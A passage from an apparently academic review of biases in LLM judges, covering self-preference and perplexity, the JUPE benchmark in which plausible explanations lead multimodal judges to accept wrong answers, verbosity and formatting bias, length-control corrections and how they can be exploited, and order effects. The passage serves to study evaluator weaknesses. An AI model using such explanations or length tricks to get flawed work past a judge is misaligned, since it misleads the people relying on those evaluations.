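A judge without any bias could get nearly the same score. Suppose that GPT-4's answer is better in 90 of 100 pairs, that people vote for the worse answer one time in ten, and that the judge is never wrong. People then prefer GPT-4's answer in 82 pairs, and the judge agrees in 81 of them. They prefer the other answer in 18 pairs, but they are mistaken in half of these, so the judge agrees in only nine. The bias score is 0.99 − 0.50 = 0.49. These invented figures don't show that GPT-4 was unbiased, but they do show that the score mixes self-preference with the fact that GPT-4 usually wrote the better answer. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) corrects for this by subtracting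 independent "gold" judgments of quality from the judge's scores for its own answers. With that correction, larger models tended to show less self-preference than smaller ones.

Wataoka and colleagues then looked for the cause. They sorted the pairs of answers by their difference in perplexity and compared how often judges and people chose the first answer. Most of the judges favoured the answer with lower perplexity, and four of the six did so clearly more than people did. For most judges, the pattern was about the same whether or not one of the answers was their own. This supports the idea that self-preference comes from familiarity. The analysis needs token probabilities, which OpenAI did not provide for GPT-4, so it excludes the judge with the largest bias. The six remaining judges all date from 2023, although Wataoka and colleagues found the same tendency in Llama 2 and Llama 3 models.

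*Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators* (2024) found something similar for GPT-4 as a judge of news summaries. Summaries that got top marks from GPT-4 had lower average perplexity than those that got top marks from experts. GPT-4 also gave lower ratings when the original article had higher perplexity, even though it was not asked to rate the article. The experts' ratings showed no such relation.

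Familiarity is only part of the explanation, though. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) compared outputs within the quarter that had the lowest perplexity for each judge. If perplexity were the only cause of self-preference, the self-preference ratio in that quarter should have been 1. It was 1.48 on a coding benchmark and 1.03 on a health benchmark, so perplexity may account for nearly all of the effect in health but much less of it in coding. In *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026), which studied judges choosing between answers in different languages, the correlation between preference and perplexity difference was only about −0.3 to −0.4. Squared, these correlations mean that perplexity can account for about 9% to 16% of the variation in preference.

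#### Familiarity and quality

The harder problem is that familiar text is often better. In *Evaluating the Evaluator*, Murugadoss, Poelitz and colleagues (2025) used perplexity alone as a quality score, without a judge prompt. On criteria about how a text reads, this score correlated with human ratings at 0.51, compared with 0.44 for prompted judges. On a collection of step-by-step reasoning problems, the correlation was only 0.159, compared with 0.392 for judges given a full scoring guide.

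A judge that relied on familiarity would therefore assess clarity fairly well but do badly at assessing whether the reasoning holds up. The image judge of Quiles-Ramírez and colleagues showed roughly this pattern, with good agreement on comprehensibility and poor agreement on hallucinated claims, although ceiling effects could also explain that. Correcting every score for perplexity would also be a mistake, because it would remove some of what people are rating when they rate readability.

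Comparing several models can help separate text that every model finds easy to predict from text familiar to only one of them. *One Bias After Another* (2026) takes a text's likelihood under one model, subtracts the average over a panel of models, and checks whether reward models' scores track the difference. It suggests that reward models may pick up the recognisable styles of the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, which are common in public preference data. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) controls for each answer's likelihood under the judge when measuring preference for the judge's own model family. A study of explanation methods could use the same control whenever an LLM writes the narratives.

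### Following judges through their training

If preference training makes judges favor predictable text, they should favor it more as training proceeds. Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026), in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, tested this on two families of small open models, OLMo-2 and Zephyr, whose developers released a copy after each training stage. Every copy wrote short stories and judged pairs of stories from the other family. Nik Khah and Bahreini then estimated how much each judge's choices depended on the difference in predictability between the two stories, with length held fixed.

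Preference training made the models write more predictable stories, as expected. Measured with a model from the other family that had no preference training, the trained OLMo-2 models' stories were 7% to 9% less surprising per token than the OLMo-2 base model's, and the drop for Zephyr was 24% to 25%. The models' judgments of which story was better changed little. The preference for the more predictable story grew by less than one percentage point in every trained judge, although the data cannot exclude growth of up to about five points on the pairs with the widest gap in predictability. Before any preference training, OLMo-2 already leaned slightly toward predictable stories, and Zephyr leaned slightly the other way.

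This is the most direct test of the training account, and its result counts against that account. The test covers only ten story prompts and models with 7 billion parameters, so larger models judging explanations could behave differently. But it suggests that some of the apparent preference for familiar text in other studies comes from other factors that tend to accompany such text. The trained judges did become more sensitive to length and display order.

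Nik Khah and Bahreini also found a more basic failure. When asked which story was more creative, the trained judges no longer reliably preferred a story to the same words in random order, and one chose the scrambled version 87% of the time. All judges passed this check when asked which story was better. It would be wise to test a small judge on scrambled text before asking it to assess an unusual quality, such as the "narrativity" of an explanation.

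### The JUPE experiment

The studies of perplexity compare texts that differ in many ways. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark, JUPE (Judge Under Plausible Explanation), that changes only the explanation accompanying an answer and keeps the image, question and answer the same.

The main set has 180 questions about medical images, charts and pictures that tend to cause hallucinations. GPT-5.4 mini answered each of them, getting 84 right and 96 wrong. Cai and colleagues then showed each answer to 14 judges that accept both images and text, with no explanation or with one of several kinds:

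- A plain explanation, in which GPT-5.4 mini justifies the answer after the fact.
- A chain of thought, which is the reasoning it wrote while producing the answer.
- A persuasive argument, which rewrites that reasoning using one of 41 persuasion techniques, such as flattery, threats or expert endorsement.
- A vacuous explanation, which sounds like reasoning but says nothing about the question.
- A mismatched explanation, which is a chain of thought from another question in the same domain.

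In the plain explanation for one chart, Pakistan's line ends lowest and Ethiopia's just above it, so Ethiopia has the second-lowest value. The vacuous text mentions "several key visual elements" and a "coherent interpretation" without specifying any. Cai and colleagues asked for 80 to 100 words in each plausible explanation, so these explanations hardly vary in length.

The judge sees the image but not the correct answer. It marks the answer it is judging as definitely incorrect, probably incorrect, probably correct or definitely correct, and either of the first two labels counts as a rejection. The correct rejection rate (CRR) is the share of wrong answers that the judge rejects. The incorrect rejection rate (IRR) is the share of right answers that it rejects. A good judge has a high CRR and a low IRR.

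| Explanation shown | CRR | IRR | Change in criterion c | Change in discriminability d' |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.4% | 23.3% | | |
| Plain | 29.7% | 12.6% | −0.39 | +0.04 |
| Chain of thought | 28.6% | 11.7% | −0.45 | +0.09 |
| Persuasive | 29.9% | 12.6% | −0.39 | +0.06 |
| Vacuous | 45.5% | 25.1% | +0.08 | +0.02 |
| Mismatched | 74.5% | 54.0% | +0.95 | +0.05 |

The rates are averages over the 14 judges. The questions were hard for the judges, which got only 52.1% right on average when they had to answer directly. They missed more than half of the wrong answers even without an explanation, and about 70% with a plausible one. They even accepted 36% to 39% of the wrong answers they had marked as definitely incorrect when a plausible explanation was added, compared with 10% when the vacuous text was added.

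Three LLM raters scored how much persuasive rhetoric each of the 41 techniques produced, and these scores had zero correlation with the drop in CRR. A calm description of what the chart supposedly shows lowered CRR as much as a threat did.

Overall accuracy barely reflects these changes, falling from 58.3% to between 56.4% and 56.7%. With plain explanations, the average judge caught about 12 fewer of the 96 wrong answers but accepted about nine more of the 84 right ones, a net loss of three answers out of 180. The loss looks small because the set has nearly equal numbers of right and wrong answers. If four out of five answers had been wrong, the same changes in CRR and IRR would have lowered accuracy by about eight points. One judge, Gemma 3-27B, became more accurate overall even though it caught fewer wrong answers.

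### Accepting more without telling better

Do explanations make judges better at telling right answers from wrong ones, or just more willing to accept? Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to analyse yes-or-no decisions, separates these two possibilities. It assumes that each answer gives the judge some impression of correctness, higher on average for right answers, and that the judge accepts whatever exceeds a threshold. Discriminability, d', is the distance between the average impressions that right and wrong answers make. The decision criterion, c, is the position of the threshold:

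d' = z(CRR) − z(IRR)

c = ½ [z(CRR) + z(IRR)]

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.16) is about −1. A higher d' means the judge discriminates better. A lower c means the judge accepts more readily, and a c of 0 means it has no bias toward accepting or rejecting.

The average rates for no explanation and for a plain one give:

| | z(CRR) | z(IRR) | d' | c |
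|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | −0.192 | −0.729 | 0.537 | −0.460 |
| Plain explanation | −0.533 | −1.145 | 0.612 | −0.839 |

The criterion falls by about 0.38, and discriminability rises by about 0.08. The judges were already lenient and became much more so, with little change in how well they told right from wrong. Cai and colleagues compute both measures for each judge before averaging them, which gives changes of −0.39 and +0.04. Their 95% interval for the change in discriminability runs from −0.16 to +0.26, so the experiment shows no clear change but doesn't rule out a modest gain or loss.

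### Empty and mismatched explanations

Among the control explanations, vacuous text made judges slightly more likely to reject an answer, so the mere presence of an explanation was not enough to persuade them. Mismatched explanations made all 14 judges more likely to reject, and on average the judges rejected more than half of the right answers. They had instructions to assess the answer, but they evidently held an irrelevant explanation against it.

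So the explanation has to support the specific answer. Cai and colleagues checked this with a separate model that estimates whether one text implies another. Plain explanations received an average score of 0.695 for implying the candidate answer, compared with 0.002 for vacuous text and 0.032 for mismatched explanations. A higher score did not always mean a larger effect, since chains of thought scored only 0.489 but lowered the CRR slightly more than plain explanations did.

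The vacuous text is also some evidence against the familiarity account. It was the most predictable text in the experiment, with a perplexity of 32 under the older model GPT-2, compared with 45 to 60 for the plausible explanations, but it did not increase acceptance. This is a weak test of fluency bias, because GPT-2 is not one of the judges, the text is a single fixed template, and human raters found it less readable than the others. But familiarity alone clearly isn't enough to get a wrong answer accepted.

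### Judges that resisted, and five warnings

Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna rejected more wrong answers when the answers came with plausible explanations than when they came without them. Pro's CRR rose from 61.5% to between 63.5% and 67.7%, and Luna's rose from 28.1% to between 34.4% and 39.3%.

Pro and Luna seem to have resisted for different reasons. Pro's criterion moved by the same small amount toward rejection whether the explanation was plausible or vacuous, so the content apparently had little effect on it. Luna became better at telling right answers from wrong ones with every kind of explanation except the mismatched one. Its resistance did not carry over completely to a second dataset, about locating objects in photographs, where its CRR fell from 75.0% to 70.8% with plain explanations.

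Accuracy on the questions does not explain which judges resisted persuasive explanations. Gemini 3 Flash answered the most questions correctly when asked directly (73.9%), yet its CRR fell by 7 to 10 points. Luna answered only 47.2% correctly. Cai and colleagues also gave the judges 70 easy questions with deliberately wrong answers. The judges could answer 93% of these questions on their own, but persuasive explanations still lowered the average CRR from 84% to 77%.

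All the commercial judges ran at their provider's lowest reasoning setting, so more reasoning might protect them from being swayed by the explanations. In one variant, six open models reasoned step by step before giving a verdict. The explanations still raised their ratings of wrong answers, though somewhat less than under the standard prompt.

Adding one sentence to the prompt gave limited protection. Cai and colleagues tested five such sentences on ten judges, excluding the two that had resisted persuasive explanations. The ten judges rejected 40.2% of wrong answers when given no explanation and 24.4% when given persuasive explanations and no added sentence.

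| Added instruction | CRR | IRR |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24.4% | 11.3% |
| Be conservative in accepting the answer | 30.4% | 14.3% |
| Work out your own answer first | 27.5% | 13.3% |
| The explanation may bias you | 25.3% | 11.7% |
| The explanation may be persuasive | 25.2% | 11.2% |
| Summarise the explanation first | 24.2% | 11.8% |

Telling judges to be conservative recovered six of the nearly 16 points lost, but most of that gain came from two small Gemma models, which improved by more than 20 points each. The other eight judges gained two points on average. The instruction also raised the IRR, as one would expect if it mainly moves the threshold for accepting an answer back up and barely changes how well judges tell right answers from wrong ones. It can still be useful when accepting a wrong answer is worse than rejecting a right one. Warning judges about bias had almost no effect.

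The effect on individual judges could differ greatly from the average. Summarising the explanation first raised the CRR of one Qwen model from 15.7% to 31.1% but lowered that of Gemma 3-27B from 28.7% to 19.9%. Researchers who borrow one of these prompts should therefore test it on the judge they plan to use.

### From judging answers to judging explanations

JUPE's judges decide whether an answer is right, given an explanation that supports it. A judge of explanation methods instead decides whether an explanation describes the explained model well, but parts of JUPE's result still apply.

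JUPE's judges could check the claims against the image. A judge of SHAP narratives or written rationales often has no comparable evidence about the explained model, so there is little reason to expect it to be less easily swayed by a coherent account. In the variant closest to explanation judging, Cai and colleagues told five judges to consider correctness, visual grounding and explanation quality together. Plain explanations still lowered the CRR by 8.3 points, compared with 12.8 under the standard prompt.

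The mismatched control suggests that judges may penalise faithful explanations that seem not to fit the answer. In the control, judges penalised text that did not fit, which is sensible when the text comes from another question. But in the German Credit letters that Van den Bulck and colleagues studied, the SHAP values showed that having no checking account counted in the applicant's favour. A letter that reported this correctly while explaining a rejection would look wrong, while a letter that falsely counted it against the applicant would seem to support the decision. If judges treat explanations of models as they treated those in JUPE, they would favour the false letter. Nobody has run that experiment, but it would be simple to set up, since each letter can be checked against the SHAP values.

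JUPE gives much less reason to think that judges will rank one plausible explanation above another for its style, because the plain, reasoned and persuasive texts all had about the same effect. A shift toward acceptance that applies equally to every explanation method would raise all their scores without changing their ranking. The ranking would change only if some methods support the output more strongly than others. For example, a narrative that argues for the prediction might gain more than a counterfactual, which describes how the prediction could have been different.

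### The judge that kept choosing the same summary

Urban's master's thesis at the University of Vienna, *Investigating LLM-as-a-Judge for Explanation Evaluation* (2026), shows how a judge's preference for certain texts can dominate the results of a test of explanations. Urban tested whether explanations help an LLM judge recognise a model's behaviour. The explained model was DistilBART, which writes one-sentence summaries of news articles. The judge was Selene-1-Mini, an 8-billion-parameter model built from Llama 3.1 and trained with DPO to evaluate text.

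In the first phase, the judge saw three articles with DistilBART's summaries, then had to pick DistilBART's summary of a new article from five candidates. The other four came from Llama-3, Flan-T5, a human journalist, and an unrelated article. In the second phase, the judge also saw which sentences or phrases in the three example articles had most influenced DistilBART, according to MExGen, an extension of LIME to generated text. If these explanations were informative, the judge should have picked the right summary more often than in the first phase.

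| Condition | Llama-3 | DistilBART (correct) | Journalist | Flan-T5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanations | 84.5% | 6.2% | 6.5% | 2.8% |
| Two most influential sentences | 82.5% | 6.8% | 6.7% | 4.0% |
| Two most influential phrases | 82.8% | 4.5% | 7.7% | 5.0% |
| Llama-3's summaries labelled as wrong examples* | 73.8% | 11.4% | 10.2% | 4.6% |
| Llama-3 removed from the candidates* | – | 32.2% | 41.6% | 26.0% |

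\* Without explanations, on a separate set of 100 articles. The other rows use 200 articles.

The judge did far worse than chance, since random guessing among five candidates would be right 20% of the time. Its written reasoning was also poor. On an article about the Duchess of Cambridge and *Vogue*, it correctly wrote that DistilBART's summaries "lack embellishments". It then chose Llama-3's summary on the grounds that it avoided unnecessary details, even though that summary was 41 words long and DistilBART's was 17.

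Urban concludes that the judge picks the most fluent candidate, whatever the question. Another obvious explanation is that the judge favors Llama-3 because the two models are related, and Urban removed Llama-3 to test this. The judge then chose the journalist's summary most often, which Urban takes as a sign that quality matters more than family. That inference is shaky, because the experiment doesn't explain why the judge chose Llama-3 more than 80% of the time when it was present. In direct comparisons, DistilBART and the journalist were nearly tied, at 99 wins to 101, while Llama-3 beat each of its three rivals at least 88% of the time, so this judge favored something specific to Llama-3's summaries.

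Fluency is only one possible cause, because Urban never measured it separately. Llama-3's summaries were also longer and more detailed, and length is a separate cue that needs its own test. They were sometimes more accurate too, since DistilBART's summaries often contain invented facts. For an article about a new technical director at the football club West Bromwich Albion, DistilBART's summary described a contract for the manager, whom the article never mentions. A judge trained to penalise false statements has to act against that training to recognise DistilBART's summaries.

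The explanations may also have been of little use for this task. News articles put the main facts first, so every candidate summarised the most influential sentences. The influential phrases pointed to the wrong summary, because Llama-3 tended to copy them word for word where DistilBART paraphrased. Adding explanations to the prompt that contained the labelled wrong examples lowered accuracy from 11.4% to 9.2% with sentences and to 8.0% with phrases.

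The thesis therefore can't establish whether MExGen's explanations are faithful to DistilBART. Because the judge picks Llama-3's summary more than four times out of five, a good explanation could make a difference in few trials, and a much better explanation method might also have scored about 6%.

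## Preference for longer explanations

In Urban's experiment, Llama-3's summaries were both longer and smoother than the ones they were compared with, so they may have won some comparisons because of their length. A judge has verbosity bias if it scores longer text higher when the extra words add no value. That condition is hard to check because an explanation can be longer for several reasons. It may contain padding, as when a letter to a rejected loan applicant gives the same reason twice. It may be more complete, for instance because it names a feature that the shorter version left out. It may also use a format that needs more words. In Cedro and Martens' loan example, five SHAP numbers take one line as a list and about 75 words as sentences.

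A judge that prefers padding is clearly at fault, but a judge should prefer the more complete explanation. A preference for sentences over a list may suit some readers and not others. Counting how often the longer explanation wins does not separate these preferences. The lenient brevity labels that Porbeck and colleagues' judges gave do not establish verbosity bias either, because a judge can tolerate length without rewarding it.

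### Padding and completeness

In 2023, Zheng and colleagues tested LLM judges on 23 answers containing numbered lists. They had GPT-4 rephrase each list without adding information and put the new version before the original, so a list of five items became ten. The extra words were almost certainly padding, and a judge failed if it called the padded answer better. Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 each failed on 91.3% of the answers (21 of 23), and GPT-4 failed on 8.7% (2 of 23). The judges always declared a tie between two identical answers, so they could recognise equal quality when the answers did not differ in length or wording.

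Later judges often don't favor answers that are longer only through repetition. Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, pasted GPT-4's answers three times in a row and had the same version of GPT-4 compare them with its ordinary answers. The tripled answers won less than half the time. Answers written to be detailed won 65.8% of the time, and answers written to be concise won 16.0%. Hu and colleagues conclude that longer answers win mainly because they usually contain more information. People had a similar preference for long answers, choosing the detailed answers 61.6% of the time and the concise ones 10.8%.

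Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, separated padding from completeness with two sets of pairs. In the 50 expansion pairs, a model lengthened a short answer without adding new facts, from 64 words to 178 on average. In the 25 truncation pairs, a program cut a full answer of about 485 words down to about 182. Different kinds of judge should respond differently:

| What the judge rewards | Expansion pairs | Truncation pairs |
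|---|---|---|
| Length alone | Prefers the longer text | Prefers the full answer |
| Content | Calls a tie or prefers the shorter text | Prefers the full answer |
| Neither | No preference either way | Picks at random |
| Brevity alone | Prefers the shorter text | Prefers the cut answer |

Soumik describes the first three kinds, and the fourth follows from the same logic. The truncation pairs are informative only when combined with the expansion pairs, because on their own they don't show whether a judge rewards length or content.

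Soumik scores the expansion pairs by subtracting the share of verdicts for the shorter text from the share for the longer text. The score runs from −1 to +1, and a judge that always declares a tie gets 0. The table gives results for a plain prompt and for one that requires step-by-step analysis first.

| Judge | Expansion score, plain | Expansion score, step by step | Full answer preferred, plain | Full answer preferred, step by step |
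|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.46 | 88% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.40 | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.32 | 100% | 96% |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.26 | 96% | 92% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.06 | 100% | 96% |

With the plain prompt, Llama and the two Gemini models favoured longer text, GPT-4o was neutral, and Claude slightly favoured shorter text (−0.12) but still chose the full answer every time. Soumik's discussion pairs Claude's −0.12 with an accuracy of 0.96, but that accuracy comes from the step-by-step prompt, where Claude scored +0.06. All five judges identified the more complete answer when completeness mattered.

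The result of −0.12 is weak evidence that Claude penalizes padding. On 50 pairs, it is a margin of six verdicts, which chance could easily produce unless Claude called all the other pairs ties. The expansion pairs also don't isolate padding as intended. In 16 of the 50, the "expanded" answer was shorter than the original, and Soumik kept these pairs and scored them by actual length. In the others, the model was told to add "detail and elaboration", which may have improved some of the very short answers.

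### The effect of formatting

Soumik also had the judges compare the same content in plain prose and in markdown, a simple markup for headings, bullet points and bold type, and showed each pair in both orders. On the same −1 to +1 scale, the preference for markdown was +0.76 for Gemini Pro, +0.72 for Gemini Flash, +0.68 for Claude, +0.40 for Llama and +0.10 for GPT-4o. Claude, which had shown no preference for padding, chose markdown in every pair on factual questions but showed no preference for either format in creative writing.

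Part of the preference for markdown might be justified, because headings and lists can make technical text easier to read. Soumik and a volunteer judged 30 of the pairs and chose markdown 57% of the time, while four of the five LLM judges chose it in 73% to 97% of the same pairs. The human sample was very small, and the two people agreed on only 53% of the pairs.

A study that compares a bulleted list of features with a paragraph could measure the judge's preference for a format rather than the quality of the explanations. Matching the number of words would not prevent this. The simplest protection is to remove the formatting from all explanations before judging, but this is not possible when researchers want to compare formats.

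### Reasoning before the verdict

Asking a judge to reason before giving a verdict seems an obvious remedy. Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues tested this in *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025), using small Qwen 3 models, which can answer directly or write out their reasoning first. For the verbosity test, another model lengthened the worse of two answers. Most of the other tests added an irrelevant cue, such as a claim that 90% of people prefer one answer. The scores below measure how well the 4-billion-parameter model's verdicts withstood these changes.

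| Bias tested | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Position | 83.4 | 91.3 |
| Majority opinion | 86.6 | 91.8 |
| Name of the answer's source | 91.2 | 93.2 |
| Demographic label | 87.8 | 93.2 |
| Irrelevant detail | 89.2 | 93.8 |
| Verbosity | 73.9 | 83.5 |

Reasoning helped most against verbosity in absolute terms, with a gain of nearly ten points, but verbosity had the lowest score both with and without it. On the benchmark's difficult chat questions, reasoning raised the model's score from 59.5 to only 71.9.

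Soumik's results suggest the opposite. Step-by-step analysis did not lower the expansion score of any of the five judges, and it moved GPT-4o from neutral to a clear preference for longer text. A more elaborate prompt also asked for scores on five criteria and was run in both orders. Four of the five judges had higher expansion scores with it than with the plain prompt.

The results probably differ because the two studies used different kinds of pairs. Jayarao and colleagues lengthened an answer that was already worse, so a judge that reasoned could find the fault. Soumik's expansion pairs usually had no fault to find, and a judge looking for a reason to prefer one text may well have chosen the longer one as "more thorough". Comparisons of explanation methods often resemble Soumik's pairs, because the judge cannot check either explanation against the explained model. Models trained to reason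 may also behave differently from models prompted to reason, and the two studies do not separate this possible effect from that of the pairs.

### Length control by regression

Researchers can also leave the judge as it is and correct its verdicts afterwards. Suppose a judge has compared explanation methods A and B on many predictions. A logistic regression estimates how much the verdicts depended on length:

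logit P(A beats B) = a + b × (length of A − length of B)

The logit of a probability p is log(p / (1 − p)), which is 0 when p is 50%. The coefficient b measures how strongly the verdicts depend on length, and a is A's advantage when the lengths are equal. Setting the length difference to zero gives the length-controlled win rate.

For example, let a = 0.2 and b = 0.6, and let B's explanation be one unit longer, such as 50 words. The logit is then 0.2 − 0.6 = −0.4, so A wins 40% of the observed comparisons. At equal length the logit is 0.2, and A wins 55%. Correcting for length therefore moves A ahead of B.

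*Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois et al., 2024) introduced a correction for answer length in a benchmark where GPT-4 compares chatbots' answers to 805 instructions with those of a baseline model. The formula includes a term for the difficulty of each instruction and compresses large length differences, so that a gap of 1,000 words counts little more than a gap of several hundred. Asking the baseline model to be concise or verbose moved its win rate between 22.9% and 64.3% before the correction, and between 41.9% and 51.6% after it. The benchmark's correlation with Chatbot Arena's ranking, which is based on human votes, rose from 0.94 to 0.98, though this increase could be due to chance (p = 0.07).

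### Length control by matching

Matching compares only texts of similar length, so it doesn't need a statistical model. Hu and colleagues prepared five reference answers to each instruction, one for each 200-word band up to 1,000 words, and compared every answer with the reference in its own band. The judge's win rates were then within about one percentage point of those from human raters. The bands are wide, however, so an answer of 210 words can still be compared with one of 390.

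*Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (Zarei, Chang and colleagues, 2026) matched lengths more tightly. Four models summarised 200 science articles, and four judges, including GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek-V3.1, compared the summaries. The longer summary won about 74% of the decided comparisons, although winners were only 13 to 14 words longer than losers on average. Zarei and colleagues then required each summary to be within 10% of a target length, which was a tenth of the article. When the models were asked for a word count, only 7% to 60% of first drafts complied, depending on the model, so a program counted the words and returned each draft for revision until it fit.

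After this, the longer summary won about 57% of the time, down from 74%, so many verdicts had depended on length or something that came with it. The extra words were not necessarily padding, because a longer summary can also contain another useful fact.

### Objections to length control

Length control can remove credit for detail that the reader needs. The coefficient b captures everything that tends to accompany length, including completeness. An explanation that names five influential features may help a person predict far more of the explained model's outputs than one that names a single feature, but the regression would attribute part of that advantage to length. Hu and colleagues found large gaps of this kind between the regression's results and human votes:

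| Instruction given to GPT-4 | Chosen by people | Judge, uncorrected | Judge, length-controlled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Be concise | 10.8% | 16.0% | 35.2% |
| Be detailed | 61.6% | 65.8% | 54.1% |
| Be detailed, relevant and logical | 66.7% | 70.2% | 49.4% |

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the regression, which estimates the result at equal length, whereas people voted on the answers at their original lengths. But users also receive explanations at their original lengths, so the uncorrected result may be more relevant to them. Hu and colleagues acknowledge a related problem with matching lengths, which is that shortening a text can remove something important and lengthening it can add padding.

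One argument for controlling for length is that detail deserves credit only if it is correct. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) found that vision-language models judging answers about images favour the more informative answer even when it is wrong. In one benchmark, informativeness was misleading in 32% of the pairs, and the judges were right more than 65% of the time. When the researchers raised the share of misleading pairs to 50%, accuracy fell to slightly above chance.

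The other main objection is that regression needs overlap in length. If A is always terse and B always wordy, the data contain no comparisons at equal length, and the result depends on an assumption. Suppose A's explanations are always one unit shorter and win 40% of the time. The data then require only that a − b = −0.4, and all of the following fit perfectly:

| a | b | A's win rate as observed | A's win rate at equal length |
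|---|---|---|---|
| −0.4 | 0 | 40% | 40% |
| 0.2 | 0.6 | 40% | 55% |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 40% | 69% |

When the explanations from methods A and B don't overlap in length, A could be worse than B, slightly better or much better, and more comparisons of the same kind would not show which. This is common, since a SHAP list takes one line and a narrative takes a paragraph. Researchers can create overlap by producing short and long versions of each method's explanations. If changing the length would destroy a method's format, the question of which method would win at equal length may have no meaningful answer.

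The correction can also be exploited. Dubois and colleagues cut GPT-4's answers to a few characters, except for the small number that were much better than the baseline's and of similar length. The uncorrected win rate was 3.7%, but the length-controlled rate was 25.9%, because the regression attributed the losses to length. A penalty that keeps b small reduced this to 12.2%. An explanation method that returned a one-line stub whenever it failed would benefit in the same way, even if nobody intended it.

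### Consensus explanations at equal length

*Reasoning Consensus* (Parulekar, Lee and colleagues, 2026) controlled for length when comparing explanations. Its method collects 12 written reasoning chains from four models, merges equivalent steps into one graph, and gives more weight to steps that several chains share. The best-supported path to the chosen answer becomes the explanation. Claude Opus 5.5 compared this consensus path with a randomly selected path to the same answer on 1,619 questions, judging each pair in both orders.

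The judge preferred the consensus path 57% of the time. A regression controlling for length and order estimated the preference at 61% for equal length, with a 95% interval of 58% to 64%. The increase implies that the consensus paths tended to be shorter and lost comparisons because of it. The correction had the largest effect on story-based reasoning problems. For questions about assigning people to tasks, it raised the preference from 52% to 61%. On graduate-level science questions, it lowered the preference from 61% to 56%.

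The prompt instructed the judge that length was "NOT a criterion" and that having more steps or words does not make an explanation better. Even so, each doubling of one explanation's length relative to the other raised its log-odds of winning by 1.19. If the judge would otherwise be evenly split, an explanation twice as long as the other would win about 77% of the verdicts.

This is strong evidence that a 2026 frontier model still favours length, but it does not prove verbosity bias. The prompt also asked the judge to penalise gaps in the reasoning, and a longer path may have fewer gaps. If so, the length-controlled figure removes some credit that the longer explanations deserved. Expansion and truncation pairs made from the same graphs could help separate verbosity bias from a preference for fewer gaps. The 61% is based on judgments of how well each path justifies the answer, so it does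 not measure whether any of the four models reasoned that way.

### Newer judges

Other recent studies disagree about whether the preference for length persists. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 2,391 pairs of chatbot answers. The correlation between the difference in length and the verdict was below 0.011 for every judge. They conclude that verbosity bias has become small, at least under the single scoring guide they used. But the correlation could also be near zero if better answers tend to be longer and judges penalise length, because the two effects would cancel out. With this many pairs, sampling error alone would usually produce correlations further from zero, so the figures need an independent check.

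In some settings the preference has reversed. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* defines length bias as a judge's accuracy when the better answer is longer minus its accuracy when the better answer is shorter. *One Bias After Another* reports both accuracies for reward models on school maths problems:

| Reward model | Correct solution is longer | Correct solution is shorter | Length bias in points |
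|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 83.7% | 49.5% | +34.2 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 67.7% | 75.2% | −7.5 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 67.5% | 79.3% | −11.8 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 71.0% | 84.9% | −13.9 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 56.2% | 81.2% | −25.0 |

DeBERTa, the oldest of the five models, favours long solutions, while the four newer models favour short ones. Developers may have overcorrected for a known bias towards length, although these figures alone cannot establish the cause. A bias against detailed explanations would be just as unfair as the original one.

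The direction of the length bias can differ for the same model. GPT-5-mini favoured longer summaries in Zarei and colleagues' study. *LUCID* (2026) had the model grade individual steps in chains of reasoning. It accepted too few steps of every length, but the shortfall was about 30 percentage points for steps longer than 200 characters and 7 to 10 points for shorter ones. Long steps also tended to come later in the chain and to contain calculations, so length may not be the only cause. A judge's record on summaries therefore does not reliably predict how it will treat long explanations.

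## Effects of order and of labels that say an explanation is new

Length is a property of the explanation itself, but a verdict can also depend on how the judge's prompt presents it. Researchers use the terms "position bias" and "recency bias" for several such effects, which can easily be confused. Three of them occur within a single judgment:

- In a comparison, the judge may favour whichever explanation comes first or last.
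- When a prompt asks for several scores, a criterion may get a different score depending on its place in the list.
- The judge may favour a text that the prompt describes as newer, wherever it stands.

All three differ from giving extra weight to the latest turn of a conversation, which can only happen when there are several turns.

### The swap test

In a swap test, the judge compares the same two explanations twice, in opposite orders. The order cannot change which explanation is better, so a judge that picks a different explanation the second time is wrong at least once.

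Suppose a judge compares explanations from methods A and B for 100 predictions and may not declare ties. A wins 45 comparisons when it comes first and 70 when it comes second, so its average win rate is 57.5%. At least 25 verdicts changed with order alone, but the true number could be as high as 85, because changes in opposite directions cancel out in the totals:

| Outcome over the two orders | Fewest possible changes | Most possible changes |
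|---|---|---|
| A wins both times | 45 | 15 |
| B wins both times | 30 | 0 |
| The first explanation wins both times | 0 | 30 |
| The last explanation wins both times | 25 | 55 |

Both columns give the same 45 and 70 wins. In one case the judge has a stable verdict on 75 pairs, and A wins 60% of them. In the other it has a stable verdict on only 15 pairs, and A wins them all. Researchers need the individual verdicts to tell these cases apart, so a study should report how many verdicts changed as well as the average.

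Averaging a method's win rates across the two orders removes a symmetric order effect. Suppose method A would win 57.5% of comparisons without an order effect. If coming last adds 12.5 points and coming first subtracts 12.5, A's win rates are 70% and 45%, which average to 57.5%. But averaging also gives each method half a win for every pair on which the verdict changed, whatever the reason. The two explanations may be equally good, the judge may have missed a real difference, or its output may vary at random. Repeating identical prompts, as Ye and colleagues did for their consistency rate, can test for random variation.

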